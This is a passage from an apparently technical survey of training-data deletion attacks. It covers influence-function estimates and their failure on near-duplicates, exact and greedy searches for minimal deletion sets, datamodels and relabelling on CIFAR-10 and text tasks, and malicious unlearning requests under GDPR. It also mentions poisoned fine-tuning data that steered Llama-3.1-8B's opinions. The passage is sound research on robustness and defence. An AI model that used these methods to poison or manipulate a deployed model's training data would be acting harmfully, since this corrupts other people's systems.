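For two copies, each with a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 6, which matches the rise from 0.17 to 1.0. For two copies, each with a leverage of 0.01, it is 2.02. The ratio grows without limit as the leverage h approaches 1/c, where c is the number of copies.

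Groups of similar examples behave much like exact copies. This is a serious problem for predicting the effect of an attack, because the examples that support a prediction often resemble the target and therefore each other. Summing their scores underestimates the effect of deleting them together, so a target can look safer than it is.

Deletions can also cancel each other out. Suppose the adversary wants to lower the target's fitted value, and a nearby training example has a label of 5 and a fitted value of 4.8. This example pulls the line up, so deleting it would lower the target's value. But the adversary first deletes a different example, which lowers the line at the target and raises it to 5.3 at the nearby example. The nearby example now pulls the line down, so deleting it would raise the target's value again. Hu and colleagues construct cases in which deleting the two examples with the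 largest individual effects achieves less than deleting just one of them.

Amplification and cancellation between two examples depend on their cross-leverage, x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_j, which measures how much one example's label affects the other's fitted value. If all cross-leverages are zero, the exact effects of single deletions add up and the ranking finds the best set. Hu and colleagues show that a single nonzero cross-leverage can make the ranking fail.

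### Recomputing the scores after each deletion

An adversary can account for some of these interactions by deleting the top-scoring example, refitting the model, and rescoring the remaining examples before choosing the next. In the cancellation example, the nearby training example's new score would be negative, so the adversary would not delete it. Hu and colleagues prove that for two deletions in their cancellation setting, this adaptive greedy method finds the best pair if that pair includes the example with the largest individual effect.

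That condition matters because the method can't undo a deletion. In the four-example regression, it deletes P first, since P has the largest single effect, and the slope falls to 0.7. Deleting one copy then lowers the slope to 0.34, and deleting the other flips the prediction. The method therefore deletes three examples when two would be enough. Three is still a valid upper bound on the number of deletions needed, whereas the summed scores suggested that a flip was impossible.

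Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive method with a one-time ranking on three tasks: predicting the strength of concrete with linear regression, classifying waveforms with logistic regression, and classifying MNIST digits with a small neural network. The adaptive method produced larger average effects for every number of deletions they tried. They measured these effects by retraining without the sets that each method had chosen to do the most damage, as an adversary would. The comparison shows which method finds more damaging sets, but not how close either comes to finding the most damaging set possible.

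This method requires one refit per deletion, still far fewer than the greedy method of the previous section. For the neural network, Hu and colleagues averaged over five models to reduce the effect of random seeds, which multiplies the number of refits by five. They needed further approximations to make this practical.

A theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result when returns diminish with each additional choice. Amplification breaks this condition, because deleting the second copy has a larger effect than deleting the first. Hu and colleagues therefore expect even approximate solutions to be hard to guarantee.

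### Correcting the scores

A more accurate estimate of a set's effect replaces the full Hessian with the Hessian of the examples that remain. This is one step of Newton's method from the old parameters towards the new minimum. Koh and colleagues found it surprisingly accurate, and for linear regression it is exact. But each candidate set needs its own Hessian, and the estimate for a set isn't the sum of the estimates for its examples, so the adversary can't find the best set by sorting examples by their individual effects.

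*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a compromise that computes a Newton step for each single deletion and adds up the results. In linear and logistic regression, this only requires dividing each influence score by 1 − h, where h is a version of leverage suited to the model. The rescaled scores take little more computation than ordinary ones, and an adversary can still rank them.

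The rescaled scores were tested on logistic regression for images, emails and sound recordings, with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training set removed. Some of the removed sets were random, while others contained examples that shared a feature or lay close together. The rescaled scores closely matched the results of retraining in almost every case, though less closely for the sound recordings. Ordinary influence usually underestimated the effect, and for photographs of cats and dogs it also ranked the sets in the wrong order.

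These results also help explain the correlation that Koh and colleagues observed. The factor 1/(1 − h) is never less than 1, so ordinary influence generally underestimates the size of a deletion's effect. If most examples have similar leverage, it underestimates their effects by a similar factor, so their ranking is preserved.

The structured sets are a harder test than random ones, but Rubinstein and Hopkins did not search for the set whose deletion would most change a chosen prediction. In linear regression, their rescaled scores equal the exact effects of deleting single examples, which Hu and colleagues showed can fail. For the two copies in the four-example regression, the scores predict a fall of 0.33, but the actual fall is 1.0.

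Yet there is also a proof that rescaled scores work for worst-case sets. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse logistic regression on n examples with d features drawn from a normal distribution, where the number of deletions k and d are both much smaller than √n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error in the parameters for the worst set of k deletions is at most

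- (k² + kd)/n² for a Newton step and for rescaled influence
- (k² + k^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n² for ordinary influence.

When the number of features d is much larger than the number of deletions k, ordinary influence is worse by a factor of about √(d/k), which is five for 100 features and 4 deletions.

The two findings are compatible because the proof covers the worst choice of deletions, but only from data drawn at random from a normal distribution. Such data contain no duplicates or tight clusters, and with so many examples each one has very little leverage. Real training sets often contain near-copies, and an adversary would look for them. The proof therefore supports using rescaled scores only on data without such clusters.

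When removing a large random set of k out of n training examples, Rubinstein and Hopkins also multiply the rescaled scores by n/(n − k). Removing 5 per cent of the examples at random reduces the curvature of the total loss by about 5 per cent, so every parameter shift grows by about 5 per cent. They tested this correction only on random sets.

Other methods add an explicit term for interactions. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) extends the estimate of the parameter shift to second order. For the two copies, the exact fall is 1.0, which is their summed influence of 0.2 multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The second-order estimate keeps the first two terms of this series and predicts a fall of 0.36, which is better than 0.2 but still far from 1.0. Clusters with high total leverage need many more terms.

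Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead add a term for each pair of deleted examples, based on the curvature of the quantity they want to predict. They chose groups of similar examples to delete and compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. Their estimates ranked the groups more accurately than ordinary influence did in all six, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67. Basu, You and Feizi's correction was unstable.

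Heo and colleagues' groups are closer to an adversary's choice than random groups are, but they didn't select them to flip a particular prediction. A good rank correlation also doesn't show that the predicted flip point is right. Their quantity of interest was the test loss, which is nonlinear in the parameters. The fitted value in the four-example regression is linear in the slope, so their extra term is zero there and the prediction for the two copies stays at 0.2.

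### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a fast way to identify the most damaging set of any given size for a regression with one coefficient. Deleting a set S lowers the slope by exactly

(Σ x_i r_i over the deleted examples) / (Σ x_i² over the remaining examples),

where r_i is the label minus the fitted value. The numerator and denominator are both simple sums, and the interactions come entirely from dividing one by the other. The algorithm for k deletions works as follows:

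1. Start with a guess η for the largest achievable fall, such as 0.
2. Score every example by x_i r_i + η x_i² and select the k highest.
3. Compute the true fall from deleting these k examples, and use it as the new η.
4. Repeat until the selected set stops changing.

For two deletions in the four-example regression, the first round selects P and one of the copies, which gives a fall of 0.56. With η = 0.56, each copy scores 3.24 and P scores 2.36, so the second round selects both copies, which gives the fall of 1.0. The third round selects the same two and the search ends. Unlike the adaptive greedy method, this algorithm can drop P after selecting it.

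Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final set is always the best of its size, so the method finds the worst case exactly. It can therefore show that a given number of deletions is too few to flip the prediction. For one deletion, the largest fall it finds is 0.2, which proves that no single deletion flips the prediction.

The formula applies to only one regression coefficient. A regression may include other features, but the analyst must first subtract their estimated effects and keep this adjustment fixed when deleting examples. Logistic regression and neural networks don't have such a formula, so for most classifiers the method doesn't give the number of examples that must be deleted to change a prediction.

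### Predicting deletions from precomputed training runs

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a different method that also applies to neural networks and doesn't assume that training reaches a minimum. It treats the entire training run as a function of how much weight each example loses, and approximates this function with a Taylor expansion. The first-order terms describe single examples, and the higher-order terms describe interactions between examples.

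Storing all these terms is impossible for large datasets, since a million examples have about a trillion second-order terms. Gunn instead repeats the training run many times, each time changing the weights of all the examples in a random direction. Each run computes with short polynomials instead of ordinary numbers, so it yields both the first-order and higher-order effects along its direction. To predict the effect of deleting a set of examples, the method combines the stored results according to how closely each random direction matches that set.

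After this preparation, the method can predict any output of the model without retraining, including outputs nobody had considered beforehand. An adversary could therefore reuse the preparation for many targets. However, the predictions hold only for one fixed random seed.

Gunn proves an error bound for any small set of deletions, including sets of closely related examples, for which summed scores often fail. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition Gunn calls stability. The bound grows with the number of deletions, at a rate that depends on the model.

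The evidence for stability so far comes from microgpt, a tiny language model that Gunn trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. In one test, Gunn predicted how the model's loss on the name "max" would change if training had excluded all 18 names containing an "x". The higher-order predictions were more accurate than the first-order one. These 18 names are a related group rather than a random sample, but they weren't found by searching for the worst set.

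That prediction used 500 random directions, but the proof requires many more. For an error parameter of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the constants in the proof give about 80,000 training runs, though such constants often overestimate the number needed.

The 1 per cent chance of failure applies only to a set chosen independently of the random directions. An adversary who searches through a billion sets and picks the one with the most promising prediction is likely to pick one whose prediction is wrong. Extending the guarantee to all sets of 10 examples out of 10,000 at once takes about 13 times as many training runs.

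The method only predicts the effect of deleting a given set. Because it accounts for interactions between examples, the adversary can't find the best set by sorting individual scores and still needs a greedy or genetic search, using these predictions instead of retraining.

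## How many deletions real predictions withstand

The methods in the previous section propose a set of training examples to delete. If retraining without that set flips the prediction, the size of the set is an upper bound on the number of deletions needed. Several studies have each computed such bounds for hundreds of predictions.

### Text classifiers

Yang and colleagues did this for logistic regression on five tasks with two possible answers each: whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is positive, whether an essay deserves the top grade, whether a text expresses joy or sadness, and whether a post is hate speech. The training sets have between 6,920 and 18,000 examples. The model receives each text as a bag of words, which ignores word order, or as an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model BERT produces for the text.

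Their one-pass search ranks training examples by influence, much as Broderick and colleagues do, and stops when the summed scores are enough to move the target's predicted probability across the threshold between the two classes. The iterative search starts from the set this produces, estimates what the model's parameters would be without it, rescores its members and looks for a smaller subset that would still flip the prediction. It stops when the set no longer shrinks, after 2.3 passes on average.

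| Task | Features | Average set, one-pass | Average set, iterative | Inputs with a set | Inputs that flip on retraining (iterative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
| Essays | Words | 352 | 134 | 12% | 11% |
| Essays | BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotion | Words | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% |
| Emotion | BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
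| Hate speech | Words | 808 | 415 | 67% | 60% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Tweets | Words | 345 | 177 | 99% | 91% |
| Tweets | BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

The percentages are shares of all test inputs, while the averages cover only the inputs for which the search returned a set.

The iterative search finds much smaller sets, but they fail somewhat more often. For tweets with BERT features, deleting the one-pass sets and retraining flipped the prediction for 73 per cent of inputs, compared with 68 per cent for the iterative sets. The iterative search trims a set until the prediction should only just flip, so a small error in the estimate can leave the prediction unchanged. An adversary able to delete a few more examples than the search proposes would do so to allow for this error.

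The searches returned a set for only about a tenth of the essays, but this doesn't show that the other predictions are robust. The adversary can change any of them by deleting every training example of the predicted class, which leaves the learner only the other class to predict. For an essay graded below the top, that takes about 10,500 deletions out of 11,678 examples, and the minimum is probably much lower. The search fails because the summed scores never reach the threshold, however many examples it adds. It failed the same way in the four-example regression of the previous section, where two deletions were enough.

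Su, Li and Lease (2023) suspect in *Wrapper Boxes* that the threshold is the cause. Only a tenth of the essays have the top grade, yet Yang and colleagues kept the threshold at a probability of 0.5. For the hate speech data, which are similarly unbalanced, they lowered it to 0.25.

The averages also make typical predictions look more robust than they are, because a few very large sets raise them. When Su and colleagues repeated the iterative search on film reviews with BERT features, the median confirmed set had 76 examples, compared with the original average of 303. They confirmed a set for 63 per cent of the reviews, so deleting at most 76 examples, or 1.1 per cent of the training set, flips the predictions for almost a third of all test reviews.

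Deleting one training example is sometimes enough to change a prediction. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model classed a review as negative even though it praised a film for rising above its plot of sex, drugs and show tunes. Deleting a single negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs from the training data corrected the prediction. In another example, deleting one training essay about the mood of a memoir changed the predicted grade of an essay about a brave cyclist to the top grade, which was correct. Both predictions were originally wrong, so these examples provide little evidence about how easily a correct prediction flips.

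Predictions with a probability near 0.5 tend to need fewer deletions to flip, but there are many exceptions. Yang and colleagues found that deleting a small set of training texts could flip even some highly confident predictions. This can happen when the target contains a rare word. The model may give that word a large weight because of a handful of training texts, and deleting those texts removes the weight.

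### Different classifiers on the same features

The number of deletions needed to change a prediction depends heavily on the classifier, even when the data and features stay the same. Su and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, on each of two tasks, then froze it and trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of each text. In ToxiGen, which has 6,980 training examples, the task is to decide whether a statement is toxic. In E-SNLI, which has 549,361, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

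| Classifier | ToxiGen: inputs flipped | ToxiGen: median set | E-SNLI: inputs flipped | E-SNLI: median set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Logistic regression, one-pass search | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, iterative search | 26% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |

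The medians cover only the sets that flipped the prediction on retraining.

The median for nearest neighbours on ToxiGen is exact because the search carries out the optimal attack described in the first section. Half of the test inputs therefore need at least 211 deletions, or 3 per cent of the training set, however the adversary chooses them. The other figures in the ToxiGen column are only upper bounds.

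Some of those bounds are probably loose. The cluster classifier gives a text the label of the nearest cluster centre, and flipping a prediction required deleting 91 per cent of the ToxiGen training set. But the search starts by deleting the examples closest to the centre, whose removal moves the centre least. For the decision tree, the search considers only training examples that end up in the same leaf as the target, so it fails for most inputs.

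The logistic regression results on E-SNLI show why proposed deletions need to be checked by retraining. The searches proposed a set of training examples to delete for 90 per cent of inputs, but fewer than 1 in 200 of these sets flipped the prediction when the model was retrained without them. Su and colleagues suggest that the searches did poorly because they rely on a single threshold between two classes, and E-SNLI has three.

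All these figures are for fixed DeBERTa features. DeBERTa had already learned from the deleted examples during fine-tuning, so they still affect the features after deletion. If the victim fine-tuned the whole network again, the number of deletions needed could be higher or lower. The logistic regression experiments of Yang and colleagues don't have this problem, because they used BERT without fine-tuning it.

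### Datamodels: measuring the effect of each image

For neural networks trained from scratch, influence formulas are unreliable. *Datamodels* instead measures the effect of training examples by experiment. For a given target, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, train a network on it, and record the network's margin on the target.
2. Repeat this 300,000 times with different random halves.
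3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were present. It has one weight for each of the 50,000 images, and a penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero.

The fitted regression is the datamodel. The sum of its weights for a set of images predicts how far the margin falls when those images are deleted. The same 300,000 networks are used for every target, since each network can classify all the test images. Training them takes 60 processor-days at the reported speed of about 5,000 networks a day on one graphics processor.

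An influence score estimates the effect of deleting an example when all the others are present. A datamodel weight averages this effect over random training sets that lack half of the other examples. The two can differ for near-duplicates. Suppose the margin falls by 1 only when two copies of an image are both missing. Deleting either copy alone from the full training set has no effect, so the individual effects add up to 0. In the random training sets, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each copy gets a weight of 0.5. The two weights add up to 1, which is the correct effect of deleting both.

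The correction stops working for larger groups. For any one of ten copies, the other nine are all missing from only 1 in 512 random halves of the training data, so the ten weights add up to 0.02. Training on smaller subsets makes it more likely that all the copies are missing together. In a simulation with linear regression, *Datamodels* found that smaller subsets were better for detecting the effects of larger groups.

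### How many images it takes

To estimate how many deletions flip a target's prediction, *Datamodels* deletes the 10 images with the largest weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280. For each size, it trains 20 new networks and averages their margins on the target. It then interpolates between sizes to find the number of deletions at which the average margin reaches zero, which it counts as a flip.

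This estimate was often slightly too low. Retraining the networks without a set of exactly the estimated size flipped the predictions for only 67 per cent of the targets. Deleting 20 per cent more images raised this to 92 per cent, so the final estimates include the extra 20 per cent.

For about half of the 300 test images, 250 deletions or fewer (0.5 per cent of the training set) were enough to change the prediction. The paper's introduction gives a figure of under 200, or 0.4 per cent, which may leave out the extra 20 per cent. More than a quarter of the images needed fewer than 100 deletions, and a fifth needed fewer than 40.

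Some of that most fragile fifth may be images that the network misclassifies even with no deletions. The 300 images were a random sample with equal numbers from each class, and a network trained on all the data misclassifies 7 per cent of test images.

The number of deletions needed to flip a prediction depends heavily on which examples are deleted. *Datamodels* ran the same search with other rankings, including influence scores for the network's last layer and similarity in its internal representation. The best of these needed more than 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the images, over 15 times as many as the datamodels did. The predictions were equally robust in every case, so the extra deletions reflect worse rankings. A ranking better than the datamodels' might bring the number below 40.

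In a control experiment, deleting up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with a datamodel weight of zero barely changed the margin. For a typical target, then, deleting 250 well-chosen images changes the margin far more than deleting ten times as many zero-weight images.

### Why a wrong label outweighs a missing example

For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction. *Datamodels* took the training images with the largest weights for each test image and relabelled them as the wrong class to which the network already gave the highest probability for that test image.

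Logistic regression shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the model gives a training example's own label a probability of p. The example then pulls the parameters towards its label with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so a well-fitted example hardly pulls at all. Deleting it removes this pull. Relabelling it removes the pull and adds another of strength p in the opposite direction, a total change of (1 − p) + p = 1. To a first approximation,

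effect of relabelling ÷ effect of deleting = 1 / (1 − p).

The ratio is 2 for an example with p = 0.5 and 10 for one with p = 0.9. Deleting an example that the model would have predicted correctly anyway changes the model little, but giving the same example a wrong label changes it a lot, because that label conflicts with everything else the model has learned.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* compared deleting training points with relabelling them for logistic regression. It used the iterative search of Yang and colleagues to find points to delete and a one-pass search to find points to relabel.

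| Task | Training examples | Average set to delete | Average set to relabel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 440 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 637 | 139 | 4.6 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 412 | 49 | 8.3 |

The ratio for CIFAR-10 is similar, at about 7. The formula gives ratios in this range when p is between about 0.8 and 0.9, which is plausible for examples that a model fits well.

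The averages are less dependable than the ratios. For film reviews, Yang and colleagues reported averages of 151 and 303 deletions with the same search, so the sample of test inputs or the model's settings must affect the average considerably. The abstract of the relabelling paper says that relabelling fewer than 2 per cent of the training points "can always flip a prediction", but retraining confirmed a flip for between 39 and 87 per cent of test inputs, depending on the task and features.

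An adversary needs fewer deletions when the training data already contains wrong labels. The paper flipped 30 per cent of the training labels at random and looked at test inputs that the resulting model misclassified. On average, changing these predictions took about 4 deletions for film reviews, 73 for loans and 125 for hate speech. Unlike the targets in the table, these inputs were already misclassified, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole drop.

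In a separate experiment, the number of relabellings needed fell as the share of wrong labels rose from 0 to 50 per cent, but test accuracy did not noticeably decline until the share passed 30 per cent. A victim who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of robustness.

### The brittleness test

Researchers also use deletion to judge attribution methods. In the brittleness test, they take test inputs that a model classifies correctly and use each method to find the training examples that matter most to each prediction. They delete the top k, retrain, and count how many of the predictions are now wrong. The better method flips more predictions for the same k.

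The results are also lower bounds on the share of predictions that k deletions can flip. When several methods are compared on the same test, the most successful one gives the tightest bound.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) approximates the trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions. It then looks for a set of training examples whose removal makes the prediction for the target as uncertain as possible. The search picks one example at a time and takes account of those already picked, so it can avoid some of the errors of adding up scores computed separately for each example.

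Tailor and colleagues tested three versions of this method against several others. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, their versions flipped clearly more predictions than the others at every number of deletions. They also led on CIFAR-10, but TRAK, an influence-style method that compresses gradients by random projection, did almost as well. On a small language task with BERT, an influence function with an approximate Hessian worked best for small numbers of deletions, and two of the new versions caught up with it as the number grew.

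In this test, the methods could delete only training examples of the target's own class. This restriction especially helps the new method, because its Gaussian process computes uncertainty from the inputs, not their labels. Without the restriction, the method might delete examples of other classes, which can strengthen the prediction. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may have improved their results.

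The other feature is that Tailor and colleagues increase the number of deletions step by step and stop testing a target as soon as one retrained network misclassifies it. Because training is random, a target can flip by chance, and it then counts as flipped at every larger number of deletions. If each retrained network has a 2 per cent chance of misclassifying a target for reasons unrelated to the deletions, the chance of at least one such error over ten steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. Random deletion, which they include as a control, has the same problem, so the comparison between methods remains fair, but the share of flipped predictions can be too high for every method. Averaging over 20 networks for each set, as *Datamodels* does, largely avoids this.

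Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller brittleness test in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images and tried to flip 100 of its correct predictions, using four attribution methods to choose which images to delete. All four beat random deletion, even when they computed their scores on an untrained network with random weights. An adversary might therefore be able to choose useful deletions without training a model, though the result may not hold for larger training sets.

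### Choosing deletions with a surrogate

Zhang and colleagues also examined how similar a surrogate has to be to the victim model. Their victim model was a ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, trained on 5,000 images to distinguish cats from dogs. They used TRAK scores from various surrogates to predict how the victim model's outputs would change after retraining on random halves of the data, then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

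The correlation was 0.32 with a surrogate of the same design, 0.28 with one a quarter of the size, and 0.21 with a simplified version that had 1.5 per cent of the parameters. It fell to 0.10 with a ResNet-18, a deeper network with a somewhat different structure, and to 0.05 with logistic regression. Training the surrogates to imitate the victim's outputs made little difference. Knowing what type of network the victim uses therefore seems more useful to an adversary than being able to query it.

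These correlations are for random halves of the data, and a small set of deletions chosen for one target may transfer better. *Datamodels* trained a ResNet-18 without the sets it had selected for a ResNet-9. The datamodels still predicted the effects on the new network, though less accurately.

### Larger language models

BERT and DeBERTa are the largest models in the deletion experiments above, and both are small by current standards. Su and colleagues also trained their simple classifiers on features from language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3, but they measured these classifiers' accuracy and did not try to flip their predictions.

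*f-INE* applies its influence estimates to Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. The estimates reliably identified poisoned fine-tuning examples that steered the model's expressed opinions, which suggests that influence scores can pick out important examples at this scale. But the poisoned examples were designed to have a strong joint effect, and an ordinary answer may depend weakly on each of many more genuine examples.

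Confirming a set of deletions also takes much more computation for large language models. The search in *Datamodels* trains 160 networks for each target, on top of the 300,000 needed to fit the datamodels, but each network takes only 17 seconds to train. Repeating a large language model's pretraining even once to check a single set is rarely feasible. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, so it is more practical to test how many fine-tuning examples an answer depends on.

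## Deletion requests as a way to carry out the attack

Data protection law gives ordinary people some power to delete training data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. If the organisation trained a classifier on that data, the erased examples will be missing the next time it retrains. Sometimes the organisation must delete the model too. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, cite the case of Ever, a cloud storage app that the US Federal Trade Commission made delete both its users' data and the models trained on it in 2021.

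Retraining a large model after every deletion request takes too much computation. Unlearning instead updates the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted examples. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining, while approximate unlearning is designed to come close.

The right to erasure covers only a person's own data, so the adversary can no longer delete any example they like. Let C be the set of training examples that the adversary controls, either because they own them or because the owners cooperate. The deletion cost becomes

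cost_C(x) = min { |R| : R ⊆ C and Lrn(S ∖ R)(x) ≠ Lrn(S)(x) }

This is never lower than the ordinary deletion cost, and it is infinite if no subset of C flips the prediction.

In the five-nearest-neighbour example from the first section, the adversary had to delete four of six particular A examples. Someone who controls only three of those six can't flip the prediction, even if they can withdraw thousands of other examples. In general, with five neighbours and two classes, the adversary must control all but two of the A examples that lie closer to the target than the third B. On ToxiGen, flipping the median prediction took 211 deletions, so the adversary would have to control 211 of 213 specific statements.

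Other learners leave more choice about which examples to delete, but the restriction still matters. Someone who controls a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set would own only about 25 of the 250 images that *Datamodels* would delete for a typical target, and would have to replace the other 225 with less effective ones. But real people's data are not a random sample. A loan applicant's past loans probably resemble the new application more than a stranger's loans do, which makes them more useful for an attack.

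### False requests and planted data

Two other attacks work through unlearning requests, but neither relies only on deleting training data. In the first, the adversary asks a service to unlearn data that its model was never trained on. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this by submitting slightly altered copies of real training images. It tested gradient ascent, a common approximate unlearning method that adjusts the model to do worse on whatever images it receives. Ten altered images were enough to lower accuracy on the rest of CIFAR-10's training data by up to 94 percentage points. Retraining would be immune, because the altered images were never in the training set. Checking requests against stored images is difficult, since an honest user may hold a compressed copy that differs from the original more than the adversary's version does.

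In the second, the adversary plants data before training and later withdraws some of it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. The adversary contributes harmful examples along with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. They then ask the operator to erase the cancelling examples, and the harmful ones take effect. The erased examples really were in the training set, so a membership check won't stop the attack. But because the adversary could add any data they liked before training, the attack doesn't show how many deletions an untampered training set would withstand.

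### Choosing which examples to withdraw

*Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) studies requests to delete genuine training examples. Each example p that the adversary can access has a variable ω_p, which is 1 if the adversary requests its deletion and 0 if not. The adversary wants the unlearned model to assign the target to a wrong class of the adversary's choice. The attack therefore minimises the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the chosen class's score, and counts this amount as zero once the chosen class leads.

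There are far too many combinations of zeros and ones to try. Zhao and colleagues let each ω_p take any value between 0 and 1, and replace the yes-or-no choice with a smooth curve:

s(ω) = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ(2ω − 1)))

The constant φ sets how steep the curve is. With φ = 10, ω values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become about 0.002, 0.5 and 0.998, so most examples count as almost entirely kept or almost entirely deleted. A small change in ω still changes the loss a little, so the adversary can improve all the variables together by following the gradient. When the optimization ends, the adversary requests the deletion of every example with ω_p of at least 0.5.

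The search also needs to know what the model would look like after each candidate set of deletions. Zhao and colleagues take this from the unlearning method itself. For complete deletions, their main example uses the update

θᵘ = θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ s(ω_p) ∇ℓ_p(θ̂)

This is the influence estimate from the section on predicting deletions, summed over the deleted examples. The attack recomputes the target's scores at the new parameters θᵘ, so it accounts for scores that change nonlinearly with the parameters. But H is still the Hessian of the full training set, so the estimate leaves out amplification.

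That error doesn't matter to the adversary if the victim unlearns with the same formula, because the victim's model will have the same error. The attack finds deletions that flip the prediction under a particular unlearning method, and those deletions may not flip it if the victim retrains the model instead.

Zhao and colleagues also design an attack for requests that arrive one after another. The adversary owns no training data and tampers with other people's requests, for example by turning a deletion into a modification, so this attack isn't an omission attack.

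### How often the attack succeeds

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack with five unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a set of 70,692 health survey responses. Four of the methods are approximate. The first-order and second-order methods adjust the parameters using gradients, and the second-order method also uses the Hessian. Unrolling SGD adds back an estimate of what the deleted examples contributed during training. Amnesiac unlearning keeps a log of the updates made during training and reverses those that involved the deleted examples.

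The fifth method, SISA, is exact. It divides the training set into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. When someone requests a deletion, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained the example. SISA also divides each shard into slices and adds them to training one at a time, so retraining can start from a version of the model saved before the deleted example was added.

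| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10: random deletions | CIFAR-10: chosen deletions | Diabetes: random deletions | Diabetes: chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 8% | 80% | 4% | 100% |
| Second-order | 10% | 82% | 6% | 100% |
| Unrolling SGD | 6% | 78% | 4% | 100% |
| Amnesiac | 4% | 74% | 8% | 98% |
| SISA | 13% | 67% | 47% | 74% |

Each figure is the share of attacks that made the classifier predict the wrong class the adversary wanted. The comparison with random deletions shows that success depends heavily on which examples are deleted.

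The attack can require many deletions. In another test, Zhao and colleagues deleted between 1 and 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training examples, all from one class. Success rose with the number of deletions, while random deletions from the same class had little effect. On the full training set, 1 to 5 per cent is 500 to 2,500 images, or two to ten times the 250 that *Datamodels* needed for half of its targets. However, *Datamodels* counted any wrong class as a success.

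The attack also affected inputs other than the target. With amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, the same requests succeeded on 85 per cent of a group of 50 images similar to the target. The effect on groups of random images was weaker, but Zhao and colleagues still call it "impressive". A precise omission attack would not change unrelated predictions, so the effect on random images suggests that the unlearning update damaged the model more widely. An operator who checked accuracy after unlearning might notice the damage.

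Redundant data seemed to make the attack harder. Zhao and colleagues grouped the training examples of each class into clusters and made two training sets, one with 10 per cent of each cluster and one with 50 per cent. They then deleted the same number of examples per cluster, between 2 and 10, from both sets. The attack succeeded more often on the smaller set, where each deleted example had fewer similar ones left. But the smaller set also had a fifth as many examples, so each deletion removed five times as large a share of the data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of redundancy from that of size.

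An adversary who doesn't know the victim's network can choose deletions using a surrogate network. Zhao and colleagues tried this with three image networks on CIFAR-10, counting any wrong class as a success. Deletions chosen on one network worked on another between 68 and 100 per cent of the time. On Diabetes, deletions chosen for one approximate unlearning method worked against another between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. The CIFAR-10 rates are far higher than those of Barash and colleagues' black-box attacks, where the victims retrained their models. However, Zhao and colleagues give no random-deletion baseline for these transfers, so general damage to the model may account for some of the successes.

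### Missing data or faulty unlearning?

When a prediction flips after approximate unlearning, the cause may be the missing examples or an error in the update. SISA helps to tell the two causes apart because it has no approximation error. It retrains the affected models without the deleted examples, and its other models were never trained on them.

On CIFAR-10, chosen deletions succeeded more often than random ones by 54 percentage points under SISA, compared with 70 to 72 points under the approximate methods, so most of the effect remains when the unlearning is exact. On Diabetes, the gap shrinks from at least 90 points to 27 under SISA, mainly because random deletions succeed 47 per cent of the time. Many of those targets may have been so close to the class boundary that retraining a few shards flipped their predictions.

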